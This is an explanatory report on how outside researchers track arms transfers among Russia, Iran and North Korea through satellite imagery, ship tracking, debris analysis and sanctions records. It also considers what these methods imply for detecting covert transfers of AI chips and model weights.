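# Open-source intelligence on arms transfers among Russia, Iran and North Korea, and what it implies for detecting covert transfers of AI chips and model weights

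## What is being tracked, and who does the tracking

Russia, Iran and North Korea supply one another with weapons, weapon parts and military know-how. United Nations sanctions forbid much of this trade, and the three countries disclose little about it, but researchers outside government have documented a good deal of it. They buy satellite pictures of ports, track cargo ships by their radio signals, read leaked files, examine the debris of missiles and drones in Ukraine, and search trade and payment records.

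Their work also bears on a newer problem, detecting covert transfers of AI chips and model weights. Governments now restrict the export of AI accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models. Developers guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the files can run the model. Whether outsiders would notice a covert transfer of either depends on how good their methods are, which can be judged by their record of tracking the arms trade.

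### Open-source and classified intelligence

Open-source intelligence is analysis of information that people outside government can obtain, whether it is public, sold commercially or leaked. American intelligence agencies define the term slightly more narrowly. *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, limits it to intelligence derived "exclusively from publicly or commercially available information".

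Human-rights lawyers are stricter still, because they may need to put their material before a judge. Alexa Koenig of the Human Rights Center at Berkeley counts information as open source only if a person can get it by observation, request or payment, and she excludes anything obtained illegally. That would probably rule out the leaked documents from a Russian drone factory, on which much of the account of Iranian transfers relies. People who track arms use such documents, but they then have to work out whether a stolen file is genuine, altered or incomplete. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Berkeley centre, notes that lawyers must typically establish an item's authenticity and its chain of custody, the documented sequence of who held it, before a court will admit it.

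Classified intelligence comes from sources that governments keep secret, such as intercepted communications, agents and military satellites. It can reach places that no commercial camera covers, but outsiders cannot check it. One example is *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that watches for breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. The report attributes most of its figures to "an MSMT participating state", without naming the state or describing the method. It also mixes classified and open-source intelligence. Of its pictures of four Russian-flagged ships at the North Korean port of Rajin, three came from a participating state and one from a private research group.

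### The weapons and the routes

North Korea's main contribution is ammunition. According to the MSMT, deliveries began by rail in September 2023 and moved to Russian-flagged cargo ships when Russia wanted more shells than the trains were bringing. Other trains then took the cargo from ports in the Russian Far East to depots in south-west Russia, for use against Ukraine. One participating state put the 2024 total at up to 9 million rounds, along with at least 100 ballistic missiles. North Korea also sent anti-tank missiles, long-range 170mm guns and 240mm rocket launchers.

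Missiles and their launch vehicles travelled mostly by rail or on Russian military aircraft. Shells, the bulkiest and least sensitive goods, took the most visible route and sat in stacked containers beside a known pier. Outside observers therefore have a better record of shells in transit than of missiles.

Iran supplies Russia with drones and the technology to build them. In 2023 letters, the United States told the Security Council that Iran had transferred hundreds of drones to Russia. The UN Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2023) records those letters alongside flat denials from Moscow and Tehran. Russia also builds an Iranian-designed drone at the Alabuga plant in Tatarstan, so some of what Iran transfers is parts, drawings and training. The United States also accuses Russia of buying short-range ballistic missiles from Iran, and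 VOA's *It's Time to Hold Iran Accountable at the UN* (2026), an editorial on American policy, repeats the charge.

Much less is known about what Russia sends back. The MSMT report lists at least one Pantsir, a vehicle-mounted air defence system, along with jamming equipment and large amounts of refined oil. It adds that Russia gave North Korea data on how its missiles performed, which improved their guidance. The American complaint on Iran includes attack helicopters that Russia delivered in January 2026. Apart from the oil, nearly all of this rests on government claims. For some of it, such as the performance data, there could hardly be other evidence, because the transfer involves no visible cargo.

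### Which transfers break UN rules

The law on North Korea is simple. Resolution 1718, which the Security Council adopted in 2006 after the country's first nuclear test, barred all states from supplying heavy weapons to it or buying them from it. Resolution 1874 of 2009 extended the ban on purchases to all arms, and resolution 2270 of 2016 removed the last exception to the ban on supplies, which was for small arms. Since then any arms transfer to or from North Korea has been a breach, whatever its type or date, so an investigator only has to show that arms moved.

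Iran is harder because the rules changed three times between 2020 and 2025. *UN arms embargo on Iran*, a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the changes. Resolution 1747 of 2007 banned all Iranian arms exports. After the 2015 nuclear deal, resolution 2231 set end dates for these restrictions. The general ban lapsed in October 2020, and the controls on missile and drone technology lapsed in October 2023. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's "snapback" clause, which restored the old resolutions a month later.

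| Period | UN rules on arms from Iran | Status of a drone delivery to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 to October 2020 | Ban on all arms exports | Unlawful |
| October 2020 to October 2023 | Prior Council approval for missiles and drones with a range of 300 km or more, and for related technology | Unlawful according to Western states and Ukraine; Iran and Russia disagreed |
| October 2023 to September 2025 | None | Lawful under UN rules, though American, EU and British sanctions continued |
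| Since late September 2025 | Ban on all arms exports restored | Unlawful according to most Council members; Russia, China and Iran say the sanctions have ended |

For the second period, Iran argued that resolution 2231 concerned nuclear-capable systems and that its drones were not nuclear-capable. *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire* (Davenport, 2023) reports that Tehran admitted sending some drones, but only before the invasion of Ukraine. Neither point helps Iran much. According to the United Nations report, the list attached to the resolution covered drones by range, so a small warhead did not exempt them. A sale shortly before February 2022 still fell inside the restricted period.

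Under the timetable, the date of a delivery can determine whether it needed the Council's approval. A long-range drone delivered in September 2023 needed approval, but not if it was delivered that November. Debris seldom establishes that date. When Israel complained about missiles and drones that the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, had fired at it in the autumn of 2023, the UN Secretariat found that the weapons resembled earlier Iranian ones. It could not determine whether they were of Iranian origin and had left Iran before 18 October.

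Russia and China hold that resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025 and that nothing remains to enforce. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, reports that the two states have written to the revived sanctions committee that they do not consider themselves bound.

### The end of the UN Panel and what replaced it

In 2009 the Council set up its own team of investigators for North Korea, the Panel of Experts, which published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. The last, in March 2024, dealt with arms shipments to Russia. That same month Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. Shortly before the mandate expired on 30 April, three of the Panel's experts travelled to Ukraine and traced a missile that had struck Kharkiv to North Korea.

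Eleven states founded the MSMT in October 2024 to take over the Panel's work: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In MSMT's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, they spoke of a "monitoring gap" and said they remained open to restoring the Panel in its old form. Unlike the Panel, the MSMT has no Council mandate and its members all belong to one side of the dispute, which affects how far one should rely on it. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to grant it less authority than a body with a Council mandate. North Korea calls it a "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, 2026).

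The name-calling doesn't show whether the MSMT is accurate, and the team does take some care. It gave 35 countries notice and a chance to respond before it published *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). In that report, the team concedes that it cannot independently verify everything it takes from the press.

A more practical limit is how little the MSMT publishes. The Panel reported twice a year. By September 2026 the MSMT had issued three reports, one each on arms, cyber activity and overseas workers, and the arms report covers nothing after April 2025.

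No equivalent body monitors Iran. The snapback formally revived a panel of experts, and the Secretary-General proposed members, but the committee never approved them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate. Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions a Western monitoring team modeled on the MSMT as one possible replacement.

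### The research groups

This has left private groups with a larger share of the work, and governments now quote them. The MSMT's arms report gives an outside estimate of shell deliveries alongside a participating state's figure and relies on outside specialists to identify the missiles. When the Council met on 30 April 2026 to discuss North Korea's breaches, the two briefers were a UN under-secretary-general and the head of a research group. Private groups have also taken on more of the work on other subjects. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes how a human rights group in Seoul and a British research firm, Data Desk, investigated coal shipments.

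The following organisations matter most for tracking the arms trade. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, combines satellite images with ship tracking and produced the outside estimate of shells. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) is a London defence think tank. Its Project Sandstone maps North Korea's procurement and smuggling networks, and is described in RUSI's *Open Source Intelligence and Analysis*. Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, publishes analysis of satellite images. Its *North Korea and Russia Cooperation* indexes locations including the port of Najin (also spelled Rajin), the Russian port of Dunai and the depot town of Tikhoretsk. NK Pro is the specialist analysis service of the news site NK News.

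Conflict Armament Research, also British, sends investigators to examine weapons where fighters have used or lost them. The Institute for Science and International Security, based in Washington and best known for studying nuclear programmes, has analysed the leaked papers from Alabuga.

These groups are less independent than their separate names suggest. James Byrne, who directed RUSI's open-source team, now runs the Open Source Centre and remains a fellow at RUSI, and the two organisations publish together. When the MSMT cites a finding from the Open Source Centre, a reader who counts the citation as separate evidence will be too confident.

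### Five questions

A complete case against a supplier has to establish that something moved, what it was, how much there was, who made it and who paid. Each of these calls for different evidence.

| Question | Best evidence | What it tends to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did something move? | Satellite images together with ship signals | The contents of the containers |
| What was it? | Debris and captured weapons | How many more arrived |
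| How much? | Counts of voyages and containers multiplied by a likely load; leaked contracts and production plans | Whether the assumed load is right, or whether the plan came true |
| Who made it? | Markings and serial numbers, followed by trace requests (formal questions to a manufacturer or government about who received an item) | Who resold it along the way |
| Who paid? | Leaked contracts, company registers, customs and bank records | Payment in goods or through front companies, which hide the real buyer or seller |

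The *Angara*, one of the four ships in the MSMT report, appears at Rajin in a picture from 25 October 2024. Ships normally broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but commercial tracking data show that many vessels in this small fleet kept their AIS transmitters off for months at a time. This is good evidence of a concealed voyage but poor evidence that the cargo was artillery shells, since a shipping container looks the same from above whatever is inside it.

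Debris found where weapons are used can identify them, but a few wrecks provide very little evidence about the size of the stock. Conflict Armament Research identified missiles found in Ukraine as North Korean from the design of the parts and from Korean lettering, which answers the second question and much of the fourth. But by August 2024 it had documented the remains of five, while one government counted at least 100 delivered that year.

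The evidence on payment is the weakest, partly because there may have been no payment in the ordinary sense. The MSMT names companies that helped to arrange shipments. It also describes rouble accounts at a bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia, which let North Korea make payments through two of its banks that are under UN sanctions. Those accounts show how North Korea spends money, but not how Russia paid for the shells. Russia may have paid for much of them in goods. UN rules cap North Korea's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. The Open Source Centre and the BBC counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to one Russian terminal between March and October 2024 and estimated that they carried away more than a million barrels. The tanker count cannot confirm that the oil was payment for weapons, which is an inference from the timing and from what each side needed.

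## Satellite images of ports, rail yards and ammunition depots

Commercial satellite images are the main public evidence of when and where North Korean shells left for Russia. Analysts buy pictures of a few sites, identify the ships in port, count containers and railcars, and compare each date with the next.

### Choosing the sites

Satellite companies sell images of almost any place on Earth, so the hard part is knowing where to look. For the artillery shell trade, much of that knowledge came from the US government. On 13 October 2023 the White House said that North Korea had sent Russia more than 1,000 containers of military equipment and munitions. It also said that they went by ship from Najin to Dunai, a Russian military port, and then by rail to a depot at Tikhoretsk.

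Two days later, RUSI published *The Orient Express*, by Byrne, Byrne and Somerville, which drew on dozens of high-resolution images from the preceding months. The Washington Post's *North Korea may be sending arms to Russia for Ukraine war* (2023) reported the additional finding that two ships had made at least five round trips since mid-August, a larger operation than the White House had revealed.

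Satellite imagery companies keep archives, so a tip about one place can expose months of earlier traffic, though without a tip the images may go unexamined. *Inside the Pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Russian news outlet IStories with the Open Source Centre, dates the first container deliveries to August 2023, about two months before the White House named the port.

### Ordering the images

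The usefulness of a satellite image depends most on the size of the smallest detail it shows and how soon the satellite can photograph the same site again. The figures below are approximate.

| Satellites | Type | Smallest detail | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet's main fleet | Optical | 3 m | About once a day |
| The sharpest satellites of Planet, Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Airbus | Optical | 30 to 50 cm | Daily or better, if a customer orders the picture |
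| Sentinel-2 (European, free) | Optical | 10 m | Every 5 days |
| Iceye, Capella | Radar | Under 1 m | Daily or better, on order |
| Sentinel-1 (European, free) | Radar | 5 by 20 m | Every 6 to 12 days on the same track |

A standard 20-foot container is about 6 metres long and 2.4 metres wide. In an image where each pixel is three metres across, it is two pixels long and less than one wide, so a row of containers merges into a coloured stripe. A 138-metre cargo ship is 46 pixels long and easy to find. Analysts therefore use the daily three-metre images to notice that a ship has come in, and sharper ones to count what is on the pier.

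Planet matters so much because it photographs the same places so often. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, the company runs more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day, which no commercial rival matches. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image. At $300 each, daily images of one port for five and a half months would cost about $50,000, and the shell route has at least half a dozen sites. Few research groups could pay that, so most depend on a subscription to one American company, Planet.

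### Identifying a ship and counting its cargo

To identify a ship, analysts measure its length and compare it with shipping registers. They then narrow the candidates by the position of the bridge, the number of cranes and hatches, and the colour of the hull. In NK News' *New ship joins alleged North Korea-Russia weapons trade operation*, analysts measured a vessel at Najin at around 138 metres, the largest of at least four they could tell apart there. They also established that it appeared at the pier between noon and 2:30 p.m.

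A second sighting strengthens the match. *Major Munitions Transfers from North Korea to Russia* (CSIS, 2024) reports a ship with the features of the *Maria* at Najin on 21 December 2023, and a ship with the same features at the Russian port of Vostochny four days later. Neither image shows a name, and CSIS called the ship the "probable" *Maria*. When a ship had switched off its AIS signal, CSIS treated that as further support.

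The method can't distinguish ships of very similar size. At three metres per pixel, a one-pixel error at each end of the hull changes the measured length by up to six metres. Charter 97's *North Korea Has Sharply Cut Arms Shipments To Russia* (2026), which relays an analysis by NK News, describes a ship that docked at Najin on 14 January 2026. The ship's hull measurements fitted both the *Angara* and the *Lady R*. Shipping records suggest it was the *Angara*, since IStories found that the *Angara* made a voyage to North Korea that month.

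Analysts can infer shipments by comparing the number of containers on a pier in successive images. On 13 October 2023, about 58 containers stood on Najin's middle pier, where ships load for Russia. In the next image, from 16 October, they were gone. CSIS's *Ongoing Arms Transfer Activity at Najin Port* (2023) infers that a ship called over the weekend, although it has no image of the ship. Over the same three days, the number of containers rose on the northern pier, where ships unload.

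Subtracting the container count in one image from the count in another gives only the net change. If trucks bring 30 containers to a pier and a ship takes away 58 between the two images, the counts differ by 28. An image of the ship loading or unloading is better because analysts can count the containers on its deck.

Stacking also hides containers, because an image from above shows only the top layer, but analysts can calculate a stack's height from its shadow. The height equals the length of the shadow multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 30 degrees, two stacked containers with a total height of 5.2 metres cast a nine-metre shadow. *When You Just Can’t Contain(er) Yourself* (Johnson, 2026) used this method at Nampo, a port on North Korea's west coast, and estimated a height of five to six metres, or two layers.

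With coarser images, analysts may have to measure a whole row instead. The Korea Daily's *Ship likely carrying arms to Russia spotted at North Korean port* reports a line of containers about 100 metres long beside a 110-metre ship. A line that long has room for 16 containers end to end, but the total depends on how many rows and layers there were.

### Two ports over five months

The CSIS study of February 2024 covers the period from late August 2023 to early February 2024. At Najin, CSIS had cloud-free and sharp enough images for 109 dates. It saw a ship that was probably carrying goods between North Korea and Russia on 49 of them, and grouped these sightings into at least 25 visits. At Dunai, it had usable images for 111 dates, saw a ship on 54 of them, and counted at least ten visits.

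Ships stayed at Najin for an estimated three days per visit. They were in port on 45 per cent of the dates with usable images, which would mean about 74 of roughly 165 days if the share was the same on days without an image. Ships stayed much longer at Dunai, where each visit produced more than five sightings on average, compared with two at Najin.

CSIS saw no ship at Dunai from late December to early February, despite near-daily images. It considered whether ships were avoiding the hours when satellites passed overhead, but thought this unlikely because earlier ships had stayed for days. It found bad weather, a general slowdown or the publicity from the White House more plausible, and suggested Vostochny as one place the ships might be going instead. The records that IStories obtained two years later confirm that suggestion, showing that deliveries through Dunai stopped after December 2023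 and that all the containers then went to Vostochny.

A pause at Najin itself is harder to interpret. *North Korea's Arms Shipments to Russia Decline Due to Cold Weather* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, reports that Russian ships called at least three times a month from October to December 2025 and only once in January. Ice was forming at Vostochny, and there had also been only one visit in January 2025. But Ukrainian intelligence had said in November that North Korea's stocks were running down and shipments had fallen by more than half. The images support the decline but don't show whether ice or dwindling stocks caused it.

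### How many visits go unseen

We can use the study's figures to estimate how many visits it would be expected to have missed. It had usable images for 109 of about 165 days, so the chance of having no image on a given day was 1 − 109/165, or about 0.34. If image availability is independent from day to day, the chance of missing a ship that stays *d* days is 0.34 to the power *d*.

| Days in port | Missed, if days are independent | Missed, if blank days cluster |
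|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 4% | 12% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% |

If days without an image occur independently, a three-day visit has a 4 per cent chance of going unseen, and CSIS would have missed about one such visit for every 25 it found. But cloud often lasts for several days. The last column shows the miss rates if a day without an image has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another, with the overall share of blank days still at 34 per cent. The 60 per cent is an illustrative guess, but it triples the miss rate for a three-day stay.

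Short stays lower the odds of detection further, because they allow fewer satellite passes. Many optical satellites cross a given place in mid-morning. A ship that docks at noon on Monday and leaves at nine on Wednesday morning is in port on three calendar dates, but only Tuesday's mid-morning pass can catch it. It has a 34 per cent chance of escaping that pass.

Analysts can also fail to count a ship that appears in an image, because haze may blur its outline or it may resemble a vessel on ordinary business. Two similar ships that call one after the other look like a single long visit if cloud hides the changeover. This is one reason CSIS gave its totals as "at least".

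The study's share of usable days was also higher than a full year would have yielded, because autumn and winter are relatively clear on this coast, while early summer brings fog and rain. IStories writes that the region's harsh weather leaves few clear days for watching these ports. Its shipping records added 32 deliveries to the known list, about 30 per cent of all the voyages and far more than the simple formula predicts.

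### What radar adds and loses

Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They are therefore most useful when cloudy days cluster together, which is where the calculation above is weakest. A radar satellite that passes every six days has an even chance of catching a three-day visit, whatever the weather. Adding it to the optical images would cut the miss rate for clustered cloud from 12 per cent to 6 per cent.

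A radar image has no colour, and metal surfaces scatter the pulses into bright points and streaks that can hide an object's shape. A steel ship stands out against dark water, and its length is measurable, but details of the deck are much harder to make out and closely packed containers tend to blur together. Sentinel-1 images are free but so coarse that a 138-metre ship may be only seven pixels long. They can show that some large vessel was at the pier. Sharper commercial radar satellites capture more detail, but someone has to order and pay for those images.

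Radar is therefore more useful for filling gaps in a record than for starting one. An analyst who already knows from optical images that the *Maria* was at Najin on Monday can use a radar image from Wednesday to check whether a ship of the same length is still there.

### The depots

CSIS also looked for the containers at three places in southern Russia where their rail journey ended, and found large changes.

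On 16 August 2023, the existing ammunition depot at Tikhoretsk held about 27 railcars, and diggers had started work on at least 14 new storage pits. These pits, called revetments, have earth banks around them that keep an explosion in one from setting off its neighbours. By 20 December the depot had about 280 pits, half of them occupied, and about 90 railcars. By 10 February 2024 the share of pits occupied had dropped to about 35 per cent.

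The second site, Yegorlykskaya, was a helicopter base abandoned in about 2010. Digging began there between 3 and 6 September 2023. At the end of January CSIS counted about 320 revetments, most of them in lines along the old runway and taxiways. Some held crates and containers. The change was less striking at Mozdok, an established arsenal, where there were more railcars, trucks and 20-foot containers from October onwards.

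This evidence partly fills a gap left by the port images, which can't show what is inside a container. Digging hundreds of blast-proof bays only makes sense for storing explosives. The timing also fits, since work at Tikhoretsk had begun by the time the first ships were arriving from Najin.

Satellite images of the depots don't show where the ammunition came from. Russia's own factories were also supplying the front, and Russian shells need the same kind of pit as North Korean ones. The case that North Korean ammunition went to Tikhoretsk is fairly strong, because the White House had named it as a destination. For Yegorlykskaya and Mozdok, CSIS relied mainly on timing and resemblance.

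The pits don't show the total number of containers shipped either. Half of the 280 spaces, or 140, were full, while the American government estimated that more than 10,000 containers had left North Korea by late February. A depot image shows only what is stored there on one day, and most of the cargo had either moved on or gone elsewhere.

### The rail crossing

One railway links North Korea and Russia, with yards at Tumangang on the North Korean side and Khasan on the Russian side. According to the White House, five Russian railcars crossed there in November 2022 to collect weapons, so analysts had reason to watch the crossing.

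CSIS counted about 73 railcars at Tumangang on 5 October 2023, compared with at most about 20 in five years of earlier images. In *Dramatic Increase in DPRK-Russia Border Rail Traffic After Kim-Putin Summit* (2023), CSIS judged that the traffic probably included arms, but tarpaulins covered the crates and equipment, and it could not tell which way the cars were heading. It also linked the surge to the meeting between Kim Jong Un and Vladimir Putin that September. That link looks weaker now, because a later CSIS review found that boxcars at Tumangang had already increased markedly by June.

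That review, CSIS's *Changes at Tumangang-Khasan Rail Crossing as DPRK-Russia Alliance Evolves* (2024), sorted the cars by type. Boxcars, which are enclosed and could conceal munitions, peaked at about 50 in November 2023. On 17 June 2024, just before Putin visited Pyongyang, Tumangang had only 14 boxcars, along with about 175 open ore cars and 66 tank cars. Khasan had another 112 ore cars and 33 tank cars. The yards were the busiest CSIS saw in those months, and most of the traffic was evidently coal and oil.

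Some of that coal may have been legal. UN rules let Russia export its own coal through Najin if it notifies the UN in advance, though CSIS found no public confirmation that Russia was doing so. A busy yard is therefore poor evidence of an arms shipment, and a count of all railcars is nearly useless. Only the boxcars are relevant, and they also carry ordinary goods.

Rail is harder to track in satellite images than shipping for other reasons too. A ship has a distinctive length and deck, and it may sit at a pier for days. Boxcars look alike, so an analyst who sees 50 on Monday and 50 on Thursday can't tell whether they are the same 50. A train can also cross the border between two images without stopping long in either yard, and analysts have no rail equivalent of AIS to check the images against.

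Air cargo is even harder to detect in satellite images. CSIS compared the number of aircraft at Vladivostok airport with the year before and found little change, apart from a brief rise around Kim's visit, though bad weather and a shortage of archived images hampered the comparison. It concluded that existing flights and trains could have carried any exchange of people or critical components. A pallet of AI chips on a scheduled flight would be just as hard to spot.

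### Containers, not contents

Satellite images don't show what is inside a closed container. CSIS says so in its monitoring of Najin, where it relies on the US government's statement that the port was handling munitions. In 2024 RUSI counted 27 shipments and estimated that they had moved thousands of containers, but The Washington Post's *Russia and North Korea’s military deal formalizes a bustling arms trade* (2024) notes that the contents remained unknown.

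The images confirm the government's claim about movement, since they show the ships, the route and the rising activity at the depots. Treating the images and the White House statement as separate evidence that the boxes held shells would count the same evidence twice, unless something else pointed to weapons. In this case, the earth banks at the depots and the use of a secure military port make munitions by far the most likely cargo, though they don't establish the type or number.

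Cargo arriving from Russia further complicates estimates of North Korean exports. NK News' *Russian cargo ship returns to North Korean port* describes a vessel resembling the *Lady R* that arrived with blue objects across its deck, probably containers from Russia. These might have held food, machine parts or weapons, or been empty. An analyst who counted every container on the piers as a North Korean export would wrongly include such arrivals.

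Images of data centres raise the same difficulty, because a roof conceals the chips beneath it.

### Who may buy the pictures

Analysts can use only the images companies agree to sell, and access became less reliable in 2025 and 2026. The first interruption was short. DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025) reported on 7 March that Ukraine had lost access to images it received through an American government programme, after Washington suspended intelligence sharing. Maxar (2025) replied that Ukraine was not its direct customer and that any disruption was another customer's decision. Haftko's *Maxar restores access to commercial satellite imagery for Ukraine* (2025) reported that the service was back by 12 March.

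The restrictions of 2026 lasted much longer. On 6 March, a week into the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Planet imposed a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran. On 4 April the hold became indefinite. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the American government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the region. Vantor also restricted access but told CJR that it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

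The stated purpose was to stop Iran from using the images to target American forces. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay would have been enough to do that. He suspected that anything beyond that was due to embarrassment over what the images had revealed, including damage from a strike on a school.

The US government can order satellite companies to withhold images for reasons of national security, as well as ask them to. This power, called "shutter control", is part of the terms of the federal licence that operators need. The government has never formally used it, and may not need to, because it is also the companies' largest customer (Militarnyi, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery*, 2026).

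Access has partly recovered. In early July Planet reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to the Russian-language news report *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). Its satellites had kept collecting images during the blackout, so researchers could reconstruct much of what they had been unable to watch. But companies take many of their sharper images only when a customer orders them, and those that nobody ordered during the blackout cannot be bought later. In October the American reseller Apollo Mapping was still telling clients about zones where it could not deliver high-resolution images, some of them in Europe and North America, though the zones had shrunk considerably (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*).

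The restrictions limited monitoring of Iran's arms shipments more than North Korea's. A hold on images of all of Iran covers its Caspian ports, where the sea route to Russia begins. North Korean ports lay outside the restricted region, and Johnson was able to use a Planet image of Nampo from 23 October 2026.

Foreign sellers can partly replace the images that American companies withhold. According to a former American official, in an account relayed by Militarnyi, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places after American companies cut off supply. Such images need checking, since the seller may have an interest in what they show. Washington Post journalists faced an extreme case when Iran published its own satellite pictures of damaged American bases. They used the pictures only after laying them over older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones and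 finding that the features matched.

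## Ship tracking when ships hide their position

A satellite image shows a ship at a pier on one day but not the rest of its voyage. For most merchant ships, AIS position broadcasts show the rest. The ships that carried North Korean shells rarely transmitted, so analysts had to learn what they could from missing and false signals.

### What a ship broadcasts

An AIS transmitter sends two kinds of message by VHF radio. While the ship is moving, it sends a position report every few seconds with a nine-digit radio identity number and the ship's satellite-navigation coordinates, course and speed. Every six minutes it sends a second message with the ship's name, type, dimensions, destination and draught (how deep the ship sits in the water). This message also includes the IMO number, which stays with the hull when an owner renames the ship. The crew enter the destination and draught by hand, so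 these may be out of date or wrong even when the crew aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* that the system was designed to prevent collisions. Remote monitoring came later. Other ships and coastal stations receive the signal within some tens of nautical miles, and satellites pick it up farther out. Commercial services combine these signals into tracks and sell them. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Uses Caspian Sea to Send Weapons to Russia*, international rules require most vessels to carry the system and, with limited exceptions, to transmit at all times. But a captain can still turn it off.

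### Silence, false positions and borrowed identities

Most of the shell ships stopped broadcasting their positions. IStories found only one period during the operation when the *Angara* broadcast its true position, from 22 July to 10 August 2023. In that time the ship made a round trip from Vladivostok to Tianjin in China and then sailed to the Russian island of Sakhalin.

A ship can also broadcast a false position, because the transmitter sends whatever coordinates it receives. The Maritime Executive's *Russia's "Syria Express" Convoys May Be Combining Multiple AIS Tricks* follows the *Sparta*, a sanctioned Russian cargo ship that left Kaliningrad in April 2026 and joined a convoy that declared Port Said in Egypt as its destination. On 8 May the *Sparta*'s signal put it back in Kaliningrad, moving at 49.8 knots (nautical miles per hour). Two days later a satellite photographed the convoy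 south-west of Malta, and on 11 May the convoy was at Tartus in Syria. The article describes the Kaliningrad signal only as possible "spoofing" (deliberate falsification). This caution is reasonable, because a corrupted message or someone else transmitting under the ship's identification number would look the same.

Some ships use another ship's identification number. The industry calls a ship a "zombie" if the number belonged to a ship that has been scrapped. Windward's *Iran War Maritime Intelligence Daily* (2026), a bulletin from a ship-tracking company, reported a zombie gas carrier in March 2026. If the original ship is still sailing, both ships appear under one identity and the plotted track jumps between them. A scrapped ship sends no signal, so the track doesn't jump, and analysts have to check the number against demolition records or compare the registered length with the length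 in a satellite image.

### How analysts look for silent ships

The cheapest method uses AIS data alone. Software joins a ship's messages into a track and works out where the ship should have reported but didn't. *A Hybrid Framework for Maritime Surveillance* does this with a grid of squares about 156 km across, marking each square in which a message is missing. Other analysts count only gaps above a minimum duration. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping data company, ignores gaps shorter than 30 hours, which removes many brief failures but also some real port calls. A ship that stops transmitting 50 nautical miles from port and sails at 10 knots needs five hours each way, so it could spend almost 20 hours at the pier and the gap would still be ignored.

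A list of AIS gaps can also help identify a photographed ship. In *Recent Activity at Nampo*, Berger (2018) describes how her team looks for nearby ships whose AIS was off when the image was taken, then compares their outlines with the ship in the image. This works only occasionally. For example, she could not identify two coal ships, about 160 and 168 metres long, at the North Korean port of Nampo.

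Matching works in the other direction, from the image to the AIS data:

1. Software finds objects that stand out from the water in a radar or optical image.
2. It discards land, piers and other fixed structures.
3. It estimates where each broadcasting ship was at the moment of the image, using the messages before and after.
4. It pairs each object with a broadcasting ship if the position and length agree.
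5. The objects left over are possible dark vessels, meaning ships with their AIS off.

The third step limits the accuracy. A ship sailing at 12 knots covers two nautical miles in ten minutes, so if its last message is ten minutes old, several objects in a crowded anchorage may be that ship. Ports, where arms shipments load and unload, also make the second step harder, because cranes and quays show up brightly on radar too. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), a proposed system for finding dark vessels, therefore calls for measuring false detections near the shore separately.

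Satellites can also locate a ship by its other radio emissions. A crew that turns off AIS usually leaves the radar on to navigate at night and in fog. Suppose three satellites flying in formation receive the same radar pulse. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the pulse reaches the first satellite 100 microseconds before the second, the ship is 30 km closer to the first. The points on the sea that fit this difference form a curve. Comparing the first satellite with the third gives another curve, and the ship lies where the two cross. Analysts still need an image or a known radar signature to identify the ship.

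The simplest way to check a ship's declared destination is to look in that port's own register. The shell ships' papers often listed Busan as the destination, so the Open Source Centre searched South Korean registers for them and found no record of a call there. This method works only if the port's authorities keep honest records and let outsiders see them, which rules out Najin.

### Could it be the same ship?

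When analysts think they have seen one ship in two places, they can test whether it had time to make the trip. The distance by sea divided by the time between the sightings must not exceed the ship's top speed.

The probable *Maria* was sighted at Najin on 21 December 2023 and at Vostochny, about 130 nautical miles away, on 25 December. To cover that distance in four days (96 hours), the ship needed to average only about 1.4 knots. An ordinary cargo ship sails at about 12 knots and would have made the trip in about 11 hours.

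| Ship | Sightings | Approximate distance (nautical miles) | Time | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maria* | Najin, then Vostochny | 130 | 4 days | 1.4 knots |
| *Lady R* | Najin, then Vostochny | 130 | 2 days | 2.7 knots |
| *Sparta* | Kaliningrad (AIS), then off Malta (image) | 3,000 | 2 days | About 60 knots |

The *Sparta* fails the test, so the AIS position was false, whoever sent it. The *Maria* passes, but this doesn't confirm a match, because almost any ship in the region would pass, including a different one with a similar hull.

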